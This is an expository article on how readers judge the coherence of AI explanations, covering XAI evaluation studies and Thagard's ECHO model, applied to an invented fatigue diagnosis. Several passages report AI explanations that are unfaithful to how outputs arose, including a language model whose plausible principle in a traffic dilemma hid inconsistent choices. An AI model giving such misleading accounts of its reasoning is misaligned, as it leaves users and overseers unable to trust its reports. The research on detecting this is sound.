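# How people judge the coherence of AI explanations: prior knowledge, the probability of causes, and cognitive load

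## What a coherent explanation is and what it takes to check one

An AI explanation is anything a person sees as the reason for an AI system's output, such as highlighted parts of the input, a rule, a similar past case or a paragraph of text. The field that develops such explanations is called explainable AI (XAI). The person who receives an explanation (the reader) has to judge it, usually without being able to look inside the system. The reader can still judge its coherence, which is whether the parts of the explanation fit together and whether the whole fits with what else the reader knows.

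Three things limit that judgement. Readers differ in domain knowledge, which is knowledge of the subject the AI is working on, not of how AI works. They have a view, often a vague one, of how probable the cause in the explanation is. They also have limited attention and limited working memory, the small store in which people hold and compare information for some seconds. Psychologists have studied all three for decades, mostly with ordinary explanations and texts. In many cases, it is an assumption that their results also hold for AI explanations.

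In an invented case, a woman of 42 tells her doctor that she has been tired for months. Her record shows that she has also gained six kilograms in that time. From the record, a medical AI outputs iron deficiency as the cause of the fatigue, with a short explanation. The explanation is that her ferritin (the protein in which the body stores iron) is low, that the body needs iron to make haemoglobin, and that with too little haemoglobin the muscles get too little oxygen. It leaves out the weight gain. Iron deficiency does not normally make people gain weight, but an underactive thyroid does, and it also makes them tired. The doctor or patient reading the explanation now has to decide whether it is sound.

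### The forms an AI explanation takes

The same output could have come with a different kind of explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 papers that propose ways to evaluate explanations, distinguishes five types. Four forms matter most for a reader like this doctor.

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a number for its relevance to the output, which an interface usually shows as highlighting. The ferritin value might be highlighted strongly, the age faintly and the weight gain not at all. A counterfactual explanation describes a minimal change to the input that would have changed the output. For example, if the ferritin had been 60 instead of 8, the system would not have output iron deficiency. An explanation by similar case shows the doctor an earlier patient, also tired and low in ferritin, with the same diagnosis. (Dembinsky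 and colleagues classify both of these as "example explanations".) A written explanation is a paragraph like the one above. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, commonly write their own explanations, which researchers call self-explanations. The remaining types in the review are concept explanations, which report that the system has detected a higher-level property such as "signs of blood loss", and surrogates, which are small readable models, such as a set of rules, that imitate the large one.

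The claims in a paragraph of text can contradict one another, but a highlighted number contains hardly any claim on its own, so readers mostly check their own interpretation of it.

### Three senses of coherence

The narrowest sense is internal coherence, which means that an explanation's parts agree with one another. In *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2024) asked 206 people to rate 30 counterfactual explanations on eight qualities. One was "consistency", defined as the parts being logically coherent and free of contradiction, and rated from 1 to 6. To vary it, the researchers changed features that people widely think of as connected, such as hours of study and average grade, sometimes in the same direction and sometimes in conflicting ones. Average ratings for single explanations ran from 1.77 to 5.43, so people did see differences.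 But the ratings of nearly all the qualities, except complexity and fairness, rose and fell together, and Domnich and colleagues suspect that people grade an explanation as a whole. If so, a low consistency score may partly reflect dislike of the explanation's advice.

Their example also shows that judging internal coherence depends partly on outside knowledge. Advice to study less and raise your grades seems contradictory only to someone who knows that studying less usually lowers grades. Likewise, if one sentence of the medical explanation described the ferritin as low and the next described the iron stores as ample, a doctor would notice the contradiction, but a patient who had never heard of ferritin would not.

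External coherence is the fit between an explanation and what the reader already knows or believes. Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of social science research on explanation, lists coherence with prior beliefs among the most important criteria by which people judge explanations, alongside probability, simplicity and generality. Much of the idea comes from the philosopher Paul Thagard, who developed it into a formal theory. Miller also describes an experiment by Read and Marcus-Newhall about a patient similar to the one above: Cheryl has gained weight, is tired and feels sick. Participants preferred to explain all three symptoms by pregnancy rather than by three separate causes. By this standard, the iron explanation is incomplete, because it accounts for the fatigue but not the weight gain. Readers notice this only if they remember the weight gain and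 know that low iron does not cause it, so the same paragraph can be coherent to the patient but not to the doctor.

The third sense of coherence concerns the AI's other behaviour. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) say that a reader who takes in an explanation forms a mental model, a hypothesis about how the output came about. They count the explanation as successful if this mental model is coherent, meaning that further observations of the system don't contradict it. They illustrate this with a ball under a cup. Someone who believes the ball still exists while hidden expects to find it when the cup is lifted, and does. In the medical case, the doctor might conclude that the system relies on the ferritin value. If the next tired patient has normal ferritin and the system again outputs iron deficiency, that result contradicts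 the doctor's mental model.

Jacovi and colleagues do not count this as a failure, because they define explanation as the whole process of testing and revising a hypothesis until no contradictions appear. The doctor might next guess that the system also gives weight to heavy periods, and try that hypothesis on more patients. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that people should be able to question a system interactively, because one paragraph will seldom resolve every contradiction.

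Nobody can observe a system on every possible patient, so the search for contradictions has to stop somewhere. Jacovi and colleagues therefore describe coherence as relative to a budget. If a "sufficient enough" search finds no contradiction, the explanation counts as "correct enough". They don't set the size of the budget, which they consider a matter for society or regulators. Under this definition, two doctors could reach opposite verdicts on the same explanation without either being mistaken, if one has watched the system on three patients and the other on three hundred.

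The definition does not require an explanation to be correct. An accurate explanation is more likely to survive further observations, so Jacovi and colleagues call accuracy useful, but not necessary. They argue that explanation methods simplify what they describe, that a completely accurate explanation people can still read is probably out of reach, and that people often accept explanations from one another without any guarantee of correctness. That seems right as a description of how people behave. It is weaker as a standard for AI explanations, because a false mental model can also survive if nobody looks at the patient who would refute it.

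Many contradictions arise from what an explanation leaves out. Jacovi and colleagues examined the common forms of explanation and considered what a reader would have to guess in each. An explanation that cites a similar case doesn't indicate which similarity mattered. The doctor will assume it was the ferritin, but the two women may also share an age and a postcode. A feature attribution marks an input without showing how the system uses it. In an example of a concept explanation, an image classifier labels a cat a carnivore, and the explanation reports that the system detected whiskers. A reader will assume these were the cat's whiskers, but the system may have been responding to blades of long grass in the background. These are thought experiments, so they show where readers could go wrong but not how often they do.

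The third sense is the easiest of the three to turn into a number. If an explanation really conveys how a system decides, someone who has read it should predict the system's answers to similar questions better than someone who has not. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran this test on 18 language models. A model answered a question, for instance whether a certain patient has heart disease, and explained its answer. An observer then had to predict the model's answer for a real record that differed in at most two features, once without the explanation and once with it. From the observers' accuracy in the two conditions Mayne and colleagues calculated

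$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) is the share of the possible improvement in observers' predictions that an explanation delivers. If observers are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 9 points out of a possible 30, or 0.3. Over 7,000 pairs of questions, the models scored between 0.11 and 0.37, so every model's explanations helped on average. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all the observers to the wrong prediction. The observers were five other language models, so the scores measure the information an explanation contains, not how much of it a human reader would extract.

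One of the misleading explanations came from OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In a traffic dilemma, driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. The model's answer was to drive straight on, and its explanation was that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the men and women were swapped, its answer was to swerve, so the men died both times. The first explanation doesn't contradict itself, and many people hold that principle, so a reader can tell that the explanation is misleading only by also seeing the model's answer to the swapped dilemma.

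### Coherence, plausibility and faithfulness

XAI researchers mostly use two other terms, plausibility and faithfulness. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation appears or how well it matches human reasoning. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the output. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) includes coherence in its definition of plausibility: a plausible explanation seems logical and coherent to its audience, whether or not it is correct or faithful to the model.

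Coherence and plausibility are different. A reader can find an explanation plausible because it is fluent or contains technical terms. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation that convinces a layperson with its terminology, while a doctor recognizes its flawed reasoning. They criticize most evaluations of plausibility for ignoring who is doing the rating. Psychologists who study reading define plausibility more narrowly. *Source credibility modulates the validation of implausible information* cites a definition of it as "the degree of fit between a given scenario and prior knowledge", which is close to external coherence. The XAI sense suits AI explanations better because it includes cases where readers find an explanation convincing without having any relevant prior knowledge.

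Faithfulness is separate from both, as adding a detail to the invented case shows. Suppose the AI learned from hospital records, and doctors at those hospitals ordered a ferritin test mainly when they already suspected iron deficiency. The mere presence of a ferritin result then predicts the diagnosis quite well, and the AI has come to rely on that. It would have output iron deficiency for this patient whatever the ferritin value was. The written explanation about low ferritin and haemoglobin is internally coherent and physiologically sound, but it does not describe how the AI reached its diagnosis.

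A faithful explanation would instead be that the system output iron deficiency because the record contains a ferritin test, regardless of the result. This would look like nonsense to the doctor, because ordering a test does not cause tiredness, and the doctor might well conclude that the explanation software is broken. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that people cannot tell from a strange explanation whether the explanation method or the model has failed. Here the method works and the model is at fault, so a doctor who dismisses the explanation misses the only warning about the model.

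Part of the confusion comes from mixing up two questions, why the patient is tired and why the system produced this output. Jacovi and colleagues restrict their definition to the second, and treat justifying a decision as a separate task. A written explanation like the one about haemoglobin can seem to answer either question, but comparing it with medical knowledge helps the doctor check only the answer to the first. Iron deficiency may well be the correct diagnosis, but that wouldn't tell the doctor how the system arrived at it.

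The same ambiguity affects the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before an answer. *State over Tokens* (2025) accepts that this text can present a valid path to the solution but argues that it is not necessarily the computation the model performed. Researchers can't look up whether an explanation is faithful, so they estimate faithfulness with indirect tests, such as the prediction test of Mayne and colleagues. Each test has its own assumptions, and according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the conclusions can vary by task and model. A reader with one explanation and one patient has little to go on besides coherence.

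### The steps of a check

Reading researchers have a fairly detailed account of how people check a text. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, summarize a leading version of it, in which three processes run automatically and in parallel. What a person is reading activates related information in memory, the mind links the new information to the old, and it then tests the links for consistency. The reader moves on once the result feels coherent enough, a point that the model's authors call the coherence threshold. It resembles the search budget of Jacovi and colleagues on a scale of seconds. For explanations in particular, *Motivated explanation* adds more deliberate work, such as judging the fit with background assumptions and weighing the evidence. Neither account is about AI. Applied to the doctor and the iron explanation, they suggest five steps:

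1. Hold the claims in mind. The doctor needs the low ferritin, the haemoglobin and the fatigue, and also the weight gain, which is in the record and not in the explanation.
2. Recall relevant facts, for example that low iron does not normally cause weight gain and that an underactive thyroid does.
3. Estimate how likely the cause is. This takes a base rate (how common iron deficiency is among tired women of this age) and an adjustment for the evidence in the case, which gives the posterior probability.
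4. Compare the claims with one another, with the recalled facts and with any rival cause.
5. Decide whether to accept the explanation, reject it or look further, say by ordering a thyroid test.

Domain knowledge mainly affects step 2. A reader who doesn't know the fact about the thyroid can't recall it, and so finds no conflict in step 4. But a reader who does know it may still not recall it. *More than true or false* (Abendroth and Richter, 2026) describes a model of reading in which a memory comes back only if it resonates strongly enough with the text. The iron explanation doesn't mention weight, so a doctor who could recite the symptoms of thyroid disease may not think of them. Beliefs come back the same way, whether or not they are true.

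The reader's sense of how probable the cause is affects step 3. It depends partly on domain knowledge, because the reader has to know the base rate, but a reader can know the base rate and fail to use it. Many readers may skip this step, since Miller reports that people often don't consider the most likely cause the best explanation. Attention and working memory matter most for steps 1 and 4, which require keeping several items in mind at once. They also affect step 5, because a tired or hurried doctor is likely to stop sooner.

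In practice the steps overlap. Abendroth and Richter distinguish routine checking, which is involuntary and takes little effort, from strategic checking, which takes time and motivation. An experienced doctor might sense that something in an explanation is wrong before working out what it is. Steps 3 to 5 are mostly strategic, so they are the ones a reader might skip.

### Rating an explanation, finding an error in it and relying on it

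Researchers measure the outcome of a check in three ways, which can give different results. They can ask people to rate an explanation, as Domnich and colleagues did. They can insert an error and see whether people find it, which requires a score that also counts false alarms. Or they can observe reliance, which is whether people follow the AI's advice. The doctor might rate the iron explanation five out of six but order a thyroid test anyway, because that is routine for tired patients. Or the doctor might spot a mistake in the sentence about haemoglobin and still reasonably accept the diagnosis, because the low ferritin supports it. Reliance also has to be measured separately for right and wrong advice, because someone who accepts all advice will score perfectly whenever the AI is right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a user study that measured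 how often people trusted an AI's wrong answers, broken down by whether they knew the answer at once, might have worked it out with more time, or could not solve the problem.

People often miss inconsistencies even when they are looking for them. Frick and Schüler asked people to read short stories and judge whether each sentence fitted everything before it. In all three experiments, participants missed at least 40% of the inconsistencies. Yet earlier experiments with similar stories had shown that people slow down when they reach an inconsistent sentence, so readers apparently often register a conflict without becoming aware of it. The stories did not involve AI, but a doctor who pauses over the iron explanation and then accepts it may have done the same thing.

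## How coherence can be computed: Thagard's theory and the ECHO program

When a reader compares an explanation with known facts and rival causes, the result is usually mixed. The iron explanation accounts for the patient's fatigue but not her weight gain, and an underactive thyroid would account for both. The reader has to combine these fits and misfits into one verdict. Paul Thagard's *Explanatory coherence* (1989) presented a detailed theory of how that could happen, together with ECHO, a computer program that implements the theory. Its examples were scientific disputes, such as Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against the phlogiston theory, and legal cases.

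### The seven principles

The theory treats coherence as a relation between two propositions, which are statements that can be true or false. Two propositions cohere if they hold together, and "incohere" if they resist holding together. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives a revised list of seven principles. Applied to the tired patient, they are:

1. Symmetry. Coherence and incoherence run both ways. If iron deficiency coheres with the fatigue, the fatigue coheres with iron deficiency to the same degree.
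2. Explanation. A hypothesis coheres with whatever it explains, and hypotheses that explain something jointly also cohere with one another. The more hypotheses an explanation needs, the weaker all these bonds are, so simple explanations have an advantage.
3. Analogy. Similar hypotheses that explain similar facts cohere. An earlier patient whose tiredness came from low iron lends some support to the same diagnosis here, which is how an explanation by similar case would work.
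4. Data priority. Observations have some acceptability of their own. The doctor can believe a ferritin result before anyone has explained it, but may still reject it as a laboratory error if it fits nothing else.
5. Contradiction. Propositions that contradict each other incohere, such as "her iron stores are low" and "her iron stores are ample".
6. Competition. Two hypotheses that explain the same fact also incohere, even if both could be true, unless one helps to explain the other or they explain something together.
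7. Acceptability. How acceptable a proposition is depends on its coherence with all the others. If much of the relevant evidence remains unexplained, a hypothesis that explains only a little of it becomes less acceptable.

The theory makes no distinction between internal and external coherence. A sentence from the AI explanation and a fact from the doctor's memory are both propositions, and the same principles apply to both.

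Of Thagard's principles, competition is the most debatable when applied to medicine. Thagard defends it with the example of the dinosaurs' extinction. A meteorite and a fall in sea level could both have contributed, but scientists treat them as rival explanations. He acknowledges that a patient can have two diseases at once, but his principle treats explanations as rivals unless the reader has a reason not to.

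### How ECHO works

ECHO represents each proposition as a unit in a network. Each unit has an activation between −1 and 1 that represents how acceptable the proposition is, with positive values meaning acceptance and negative values meaning rejection. If two propositions cohere, the program connects their units with an excitatory link, which has a positive weight; if they incohere, it uses an inhibitory link, which has a negative weight. To implement data priority, ECHO also includes an evidence unit, which always has an activation of 1 and an excitatory link to every observation.

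The user has to tell the program what explains what. For the tired patient, the input could be:

```
(EXPLAIN '(IRON-DEFICIENCY) 'FATIGUE)
(EXPLAIN '(THYROID-DISEASE) 'FATIGUE)
(DATA '(FATIGUE))
```

From these lines ECHO creates three units, an excitatory link from each disease to the fatigue, and a link from the evidence unit to the fatigue. It also adds an inhibitory link between the diseases, because both explain the same fact. All units then update at the same time, round after round, until their activations stop changing. The rule for unit $j$ is

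$$a_j(t+1) = a_j(t)(1-\theta) + \begin{cases} net_j\,(max - a_j(t)) & \text{if } net_j > 0 \\ net_j\,(a_j(t) - min) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$net_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\,a_i(t)$$

Here $a_j(t)$ is the unit's activation in round $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of its link to unit $i$. The net input is the sum of the neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of its link. The decay $\theta$ is the share of its activation that a unit loses each round. A positive net input pushes the activation towards the maximum of 1 and a negative one towards the minimum of −1, and the push weakens as the activation nears that limit. Thagard uses default values of 0.04 for excitation, −0.06 for inhibition and 0.05 for decay.

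### The medical case as a network

The numbers below come from applying this equation to the invented case, with the links from the evidence unit also set to 0.04. The first ones exclude the ferritin result, so fatigue is the only observation.

All three units start at 0. In the first round only the evidence unit is active, and it raises the fatigue to 0.04. In the second round the fatigue rises to 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0764, and each disease receives 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. In the third round each disease receives 0.04 × 0.0764 from the fatigue, minus 0.06 × 0.0016 for inhibition by its rival. This net input of 0.00296 raises each disease to about 0.0045. The diseases receive identical inputs, so they stay equal and settle at about 0.17.

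The network is at rest when the fatigue has an activation of 0.518 and each disease has an activation of 0.172. The net input to a disease is then 0.04 × 0.518 − 0.06 × 0.172 = 0.0104. Each round, this input raises the disease's activation by 0.0104 × (1 − 0.172) = 0.0086, and decay lowers it by the same amount, 0.05 × 0.172 = 0.0086.

If the doctor also remembers the weight gain and knows that thyroid disease explains it, the network gains one observation and one explanatory link. In the second round, thyroid disease receives twice as much activation as iron deficiency, 0.0032 against 0.0016. The activation of iron deficiency still rises to about 0.06 after about 20 rounds, because it explains the fatigue. But once the activation of thyroid disease exceeds two thirds of that of the fatigue, iron deficiency receives more inhibition than support. Its activation is below zero by round 50 and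 settles at −0.17, while that of thyroid disease settles at 0.51. The rejection of iron deficiency helps raise the activation of thyroid disease, because a negative activation across an inhibitory link gives a positive input.

Different readers would build different networks from the same record:

| What the reader has in mind | Iron deficiency | Thyroid disease |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, and iron deficiency as the only possible cause | 0.29 | – |
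| Fatigue, and both possible causes | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Fatigue and weight gain, and both causes | −0.17 | 0.51 |
| Fatigue, weight gain and low ferritin, and both causes | 0.32 | 0.32 |

The patient, who may never have heard of thyroid disease, accepts the AI's diagnosis more firmly (0.29) than a doctor who knows of both diseases and considers only the fatigue (0.17). A doctor who sees the weight gain but doesn't know that thyroid disease causes it also stays at 0.17 or slightly below, because the unit for weight gain has no link to either disease. One missing piece of knowledge can therefore make the difference between weakly accepting the diagnosis and rejecting it, even though all these readers reason by the same rule.

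The last row restores the ferritin result, which only iron deficiency explains. Each disease now explains the fatigue and one other observation, and both are moderately accepted. This is sensible, since the patient may have both diseases and a thyroid test would be worthwhile. But the competition principle makes this outcome harder to reach. Without the inhibitory link, both diseases would have settled at 0.48.

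The example shows how the theory would apply to readers of an AI explanation, but it is not evidence that they judge this way. The tests described below all used ordinary explanations, so using ECHO to model such readers is an extrapolation.

### Tests on people

In a series of studies published in 1993, Read and Marcus-Newhall used the story of Cheryl and her three symptoms to test the theory. According to Miller, different groups of participants received different types of explanation. Each narrow explanation gave a cause for one symptom: Cheryl had stopped exercising (weight gain), had mononucleosis (fatigue), or had a stomach virus (nausea). The broad explanation was that she was pregnant, and the conjunctive one was that she had stopped exercising and had both illnesses. Participants preferred pregnancy to the conjunction, as the simplicity part of the second principle predicts. They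 also preferred explanations that covered more of the symptoms.

Simplicity here means the number of causes in an explanation, a measure that *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* calls node simplicity. A single cause, such as pregnancy, may also be more probable than three separate causes at once, so Lombrozo (2007) studied simplicity and probability together in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*.

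Van Overwalle's (1997) critique of ECHO, *Causal Explanation as Constraint Satisfaction*, summarizes the other results of the series. Participants rated an explanation more highly if something else explained it, and its strength also depended on whether alternatives were available. Read and Marcus-Newhall closely reproduced participants' ratings with ECHO.

Another experiment made almost the same change as adding the weight gain in the medical case. In *Modeling an Experimental Study of Explanatory Coherence*, Schank and Ranney had 48 people read short texts about invented disputes and rate how believable each statement was, from 1 to 7. In one text, Sue thinks that an atomic particle is a "zipton" and Amy thinks it is a "blinkon". Each hypothesis explains two of three observations, but Sue's has some extra support because physicists think ziptons are rather common. Sue's hypothesis came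 out ahead in ECHO. When Schank and Ranney added a fourth observation that only Amy's hypothesis explains, Amy's came out ahead instead.

Readers also responded to the added evidence, but by well under one point on the scale. Averaged over the four texts, their rating of the hypothesis that gained an observation rose from 3.48 to 4.12. The rival's rating fell from 3.58 to 3.27, but this change was not statistically significant. The order in which readers saw the two sides of a dispute made no significant difference.

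Across all statements, ECHO's activations correlated with individual readers' ratings at 0.67 when the model used parameter values from earlier work. The correlation rose to 0.78 after Schank and Ranney adjusted the model to what they had seen in the ratings and interviews, so the higher figure is not a test of the model's predictions. Even 0.67 probably overstates the support for the theory, because readers rated the observations at around 6.5 and the hypotheses mostly between 3 and 5, and any model that favors observations over hypotheses would reproduce much of that pattern.

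One adjustment relevant to AI explanations concerns background claims, such as what physicists think about ziptons. Readers rated these claims higher than the hypotheses they supported, while ECHO did the reverse. In interviews, some readers said that people use the word "think" out of politeness when they really know something. Schank and Ranney use the term "presumed backing" for readers' assumption that there was further evidence behind a claim. They modeled this by linking the background claims to the evidence unit at half the weight of an observation. Readers also drew on outside knowledge, although the texts were designed to prevent it. One based his ratings of a text about wine on his belief that there are few types of wine.

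A reader might likewise presume that an AI had good reasons for its diagnosis. In the network with fatigue and weight gain, giving iron deficiency half the evidence weight of an observation raises its activation from −0.17 to 0.32 and lowers that of thyroid disease from 0.51 to 0.33. In this calculation, moderate trust in the system almost cancels the effect of noticing the weight gain. Experiments would be needed to show whether real readers give an AI's output that much weight.

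Other tests followed people as they changed their minds. Ranney and Thagard (1988), in *Explanatory Coherence and Belief Revision in Naïve Physics*, modelled physics beginners who predicted how objects would move and explained their predictions aloud. One of them, "Pat", believed that an object dropped by a walking man falls straight down. Later she correctly predicted that an object thrown upwards at an angle follows a curve. She then realized that at the top of the curve it moves just like the dropped object, so her two beliefs conflicted. She eventually gave up the first, even though she thought she remembered seeing such objects fall straight down. In ECHO, acceptance of the same belief rises at first, because the program treats it as an observation, then falls until the belief is rejected once the beliefs about thrown objects enter the network.

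That simulation was run after the ratings were known, but the same paper also contains a prediction. "Hal", a composite of several participants, learned that a pendulum bob released at the very end of its swing falls straight down. In ECHO, this also lowered the acceptability of Hal's belief that children can fly off the end of a playground swing, although very few participants had said they doubted it. Schank and Ranney (1992), in *Assessing Explanatory Coherence*, later asked ten students directly. After the students saw the pendulum result, their average rating of the belief that a child leaving the swing at that point would not fall straight down fell from 7.1 to 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 9. The sample was small, but this supports the theory better than a fit to known ratings does, because the prediction came first.

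### Objections and replies

A person has to tell ECHO that thyroid disease explains weight gain, and that person's choices may determine the result. Ranney and Thagard concede that there is no foolproof way to translate what people say into propositions and links. They found it hard not to add obvious links that a participant had never mentioned. They reply that they tried to include only relations that participants had used, and that they built Hal's network before adjusting any parameters.

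The 1992 study tested how much this matters. Schank and Ranney removed the students' ratings and all comments on the strength of their beliefs from the transcripts, and coders then turned the transcripts into networks. ECHO's activations correlated with the students' ratings at 0.56 overall, and at 0.25 to more than 0.80 in single simulations. Two coders working on the same transcript agreed on only about 60% of the propositions. For the propositions they shared, the activations from the two networks correlated at 0.49. On average, the coders considered 17 of the 21 contradictions in a network implicit, and 15 of those were between competing paths of the pendulum bob. The theory therefore keeps some predictive power when outsiders build the network, but the results depend heavily on who builds it. Schank and Ranney suggest that people should enter their own beliefs instead. This would be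 a sensible precaution in studies of AI explanations, because a researcher who knows medicine could easily add links to a patient's network that the patient does not make.

Another objection is that researchers choose the weights by hand. For most of the major examples, Thagard ran ECHO 1,000 times with excitation, inhibition and decay between 0.01 and 0.1, and found that it performs well as long as excitation is low relative to inhibition. Since then he has used the same default values for every example. Ranney and Thagard reproduced both Pat's and Hal's belief changes over a range of settings, including excitatory weights from 0.015 to 0.05.

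This answer works well for determining which hypothesis wins, but less well when the exact activations matter. The 1992 study set excitation at 0.03, inhibition at −0.06, decay at 0.04 and the links from the evidence unit at 0.055. With those values, thyroid disease in the medical case settles at 0.58 instead of 0.51, and iron deficiency at −0.29 instead of −0.17. The order is the same, but iron deficiency is rejected much more strongly, so single activations should not be read as measurements of belief.

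Base rates are also missing from ECHO's basic input. Iron deficiency may be far more common than thyroid disease among women of 42, but the three lines of input above don't reflect that. Thagard replies with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Mr Holmes is at work when a neighbour calls to say his burglar alarm has sounded. Either a burglary or an earthquake could have set it off, and burglaries are much more common in the area. Thagard enters each base rate as a further hypothesis, which explains the local statistics and partly explains the burglary or earthquake. He gives the link from the burglary rate to the burglary a strength of 0.1, and the matching earthquake link a strength of 0.01. The input can also specify how well a cause explains its effect, for instance if burglaries usually set off the alarm and earthquakes rarely do.

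ECHO can use base rates only if someone enters them, and it treats them as one more source of support. Probability theory instead multiplies the base rate by the weight of the evidence, so a rare enough cause remains improbable even if it explains all the evidence. Thagard accepts that ECHO may give a wrong answer where all the probabilities are known, but argues that they seldom are known in science, law, medicine and everyday life.

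Those replies do not cover Van Overwalle's objection that ECHO does not learn from experience and is insensitive to covariation, meaning how regularly a cause and its effect occur together. A doctor who has seen a hundred patients with thyroid disease, most of whom had gained weight, has better grounds for linking the two than one who read about the link once, but ECHO does not use those cases to set the link's strength. Van Overwalle proposes a network that learns its weights from examples. It reproduced Read and Marcus-Newhall's effects, often with a closer fit than ECHO. Read and Marcus-Newhall's results are therefore evidence that people care about breadth, simplicity and competition, but not that they judge these the way ECHO does.

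ECHO's principles cannot change either, because they are outside the network. Mangan and Palmer (1989), in *New science for old*, a commentary on Thagard's original article, point out that in scientific revolutions people also revise their ideas of what counts as an explanation. A doctor might similarly learn that the similar cases a particular AI system presents are often misleading, and stop giving weight to analogy. Someone would have to make that change to ECHO by hand.

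Read and Miller (1993), in *Explanatory Coherence in the Construction of Mental Models of Others*, consider it unrealistic that people could keep a large network in mind at once. Hoadley, Ranney and Schank (1994), in *WanderECHO*, found that a version of ECHO that updates one unit at a time generally fit the 48 readers' ratings better.

### Thagard's comparison with Pearl's networks

ECHO belongs to a tradition that Thagard calls explanationism, in which people judge causes by how well they explain the facts. The rival tradition, probabilism, uses probability theory. Its counterpart to ECHO is the form of probabilistic network that Pearl developed in the 1980s. Each node is a variable, such as whether the patient has thyroid disease. Arrows run from causes to effects and may not form a cycle. The network uses the base rates and the observations to calculate the posterior probability of every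 value of every variable.

For the medical case without the ferritin result, Pearl's method needs eight probabilities. Two are the base rates of the diseases. Four are the probabilities of fatigue with both diseases, with only one or the other, and with neither. The last two are the probabilities of weight gain with and without thyroid disease. ECHO needs three statements about what explains what and a list of two observations. A doctor could produce ECHO's inputs in seconds, but would have to look up or guess most of the eight probabilities.

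The gap widens quickly in larger cases, because an effect with $n$ possible causes, each either present or absent, needs a probability for each of the $2^n$ combinations. ECHO's largest network uses 143 propositions to represent the dispute between Copernicus and Ptolemy about the motion of the planets. Thagard calculated that translating it into Pearl's form would require 45,348 conditional probabilities, of which ECHO's links could supply only 469. Pearl's simplified models of causes need far fewer numbers, but Thagard objects to their assumptions. One is that an event does not happen if none of its listed causes is present, but people can be tired without having either of the two diseases.

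The two kinds of network also differ in structure. In ECHO, hypotheses that jointly explain something support each other directly, and every unit can indirectly affect every other. Pearl's networks are efficient because they exclude most of these influences. To reproduce these influences, the translation would have to merge related hypotheses into single nodes, with a value for every combination of true and false. The 80 hypotheses in the Copernicus case are all connected through support or competition, so they would become one node with $2^{80}$ values. Thagard notes that there may be more efficient ways to merge them.

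Thagard concludes that ECHO is an efficient approximation to probabilistic reasoning for people who lack the probabilities. He writes that "probabilism reigns supreme as the epistemology of Eternal Beings", but that explanationism survives for the rest of us. The comparison supports the claim about efficiency but doesn't show that people think the way ECHO computes. Thagard suggested testing this by giving people problems of increasing size, though nobody had yet done so in 1997. People should slow down sharply when many hypotheses compete or work together if they reason the way Pearl's networks compute, but not if they reason the way ECHO does.

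Thagard also expected the answer to depend on the subject. He ranked six subjects by how well he thinks explanationist models fit them, from best to worst: social reasoning, science, law, medical diagnosis, fault diagnosis in machines, and games of chance, where probabilities are the natural tool. He thinks a probabilistic program may well be better at medical diagnosis, even if it does not reason as doctors do.

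## What domain knowledge lets a reader notice

In the ECHO calculations for the tired patient, the weight gain counted against iron deficiency only if the doctor knew that thyroid disease causes weight gain. Similarly, readers can find most contradictions only if they already know a relevant fact and recall it while reading.

A reader who lacks the fact usually doesn't notice that anything is missing, because readers fill in the steps an explanation leaves out. The iron explanation leaves out how low ferritin has to fall before it causes fatigue, and whether low iron accounts for the patient's other symptoms. A doctor can fill in both from memory, but the patient can only guess. She would naturally guess that her ferritin is low enough, since the explanation mentions it, and that low iron accounts for how she has been feeling. The explanation then seems complete to her.

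If this is right, people should unknowingly read things into AI explanations that aren't there, and readers with less domain knowledge should miss more errors. The evidence for the first prediction is fairly strong, but the evidence for the second is more mixed than one might expect, partly because researchers measure knowledge in very different ways.

### Filling gaps with guesses

Jacovi and colleagues used thought experiments to work out which guesses common forms of explanation lead people to make. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) measured how often people make them. Their 200 participants, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning, saw explanations from a system that predicts a person's risk of a chronic disease from values such as glucose, insulin and body mass index (BMI). Each participant saw four kinds of explanation: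 a ranking of the values by overall importance, a chart of how the prediction changes as two of the values vary, a counterfactual, and the complete model, which was simple enough to print.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement but not the other, although both sounded relevant. With the chart, for example, the undecidable statement was that BMI and glucose had the most influence on this person's result. The researchers had picked the chart's two values at random from those that had any influence on the model's output, so their appearance in the chart didn't show that they had the most.

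Participants judged 85% of the decidable statements correctly with the chart, 68% with the ranking, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model. They did best on the undecidable statements with the counterfactual, at 39%, and significantly worse with the other three explanations. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given 33%. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than two times on average.

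Participants who wrongly thought they could judge an undecidable statement also tended to be more confident than those who saw that they could not. This difference was significant for the ranking and the complete model. Xuan and colleagues conclude that the easiest explanations are the most misleading, because people understood the chart and the ranking best and also read the most into them. The evidence that people read the most into them is weaker. Participants did worse on undecidable statements with the chart and the ranking than with the counterfactual, but not significantly worse than with the complete model, which they found hard.

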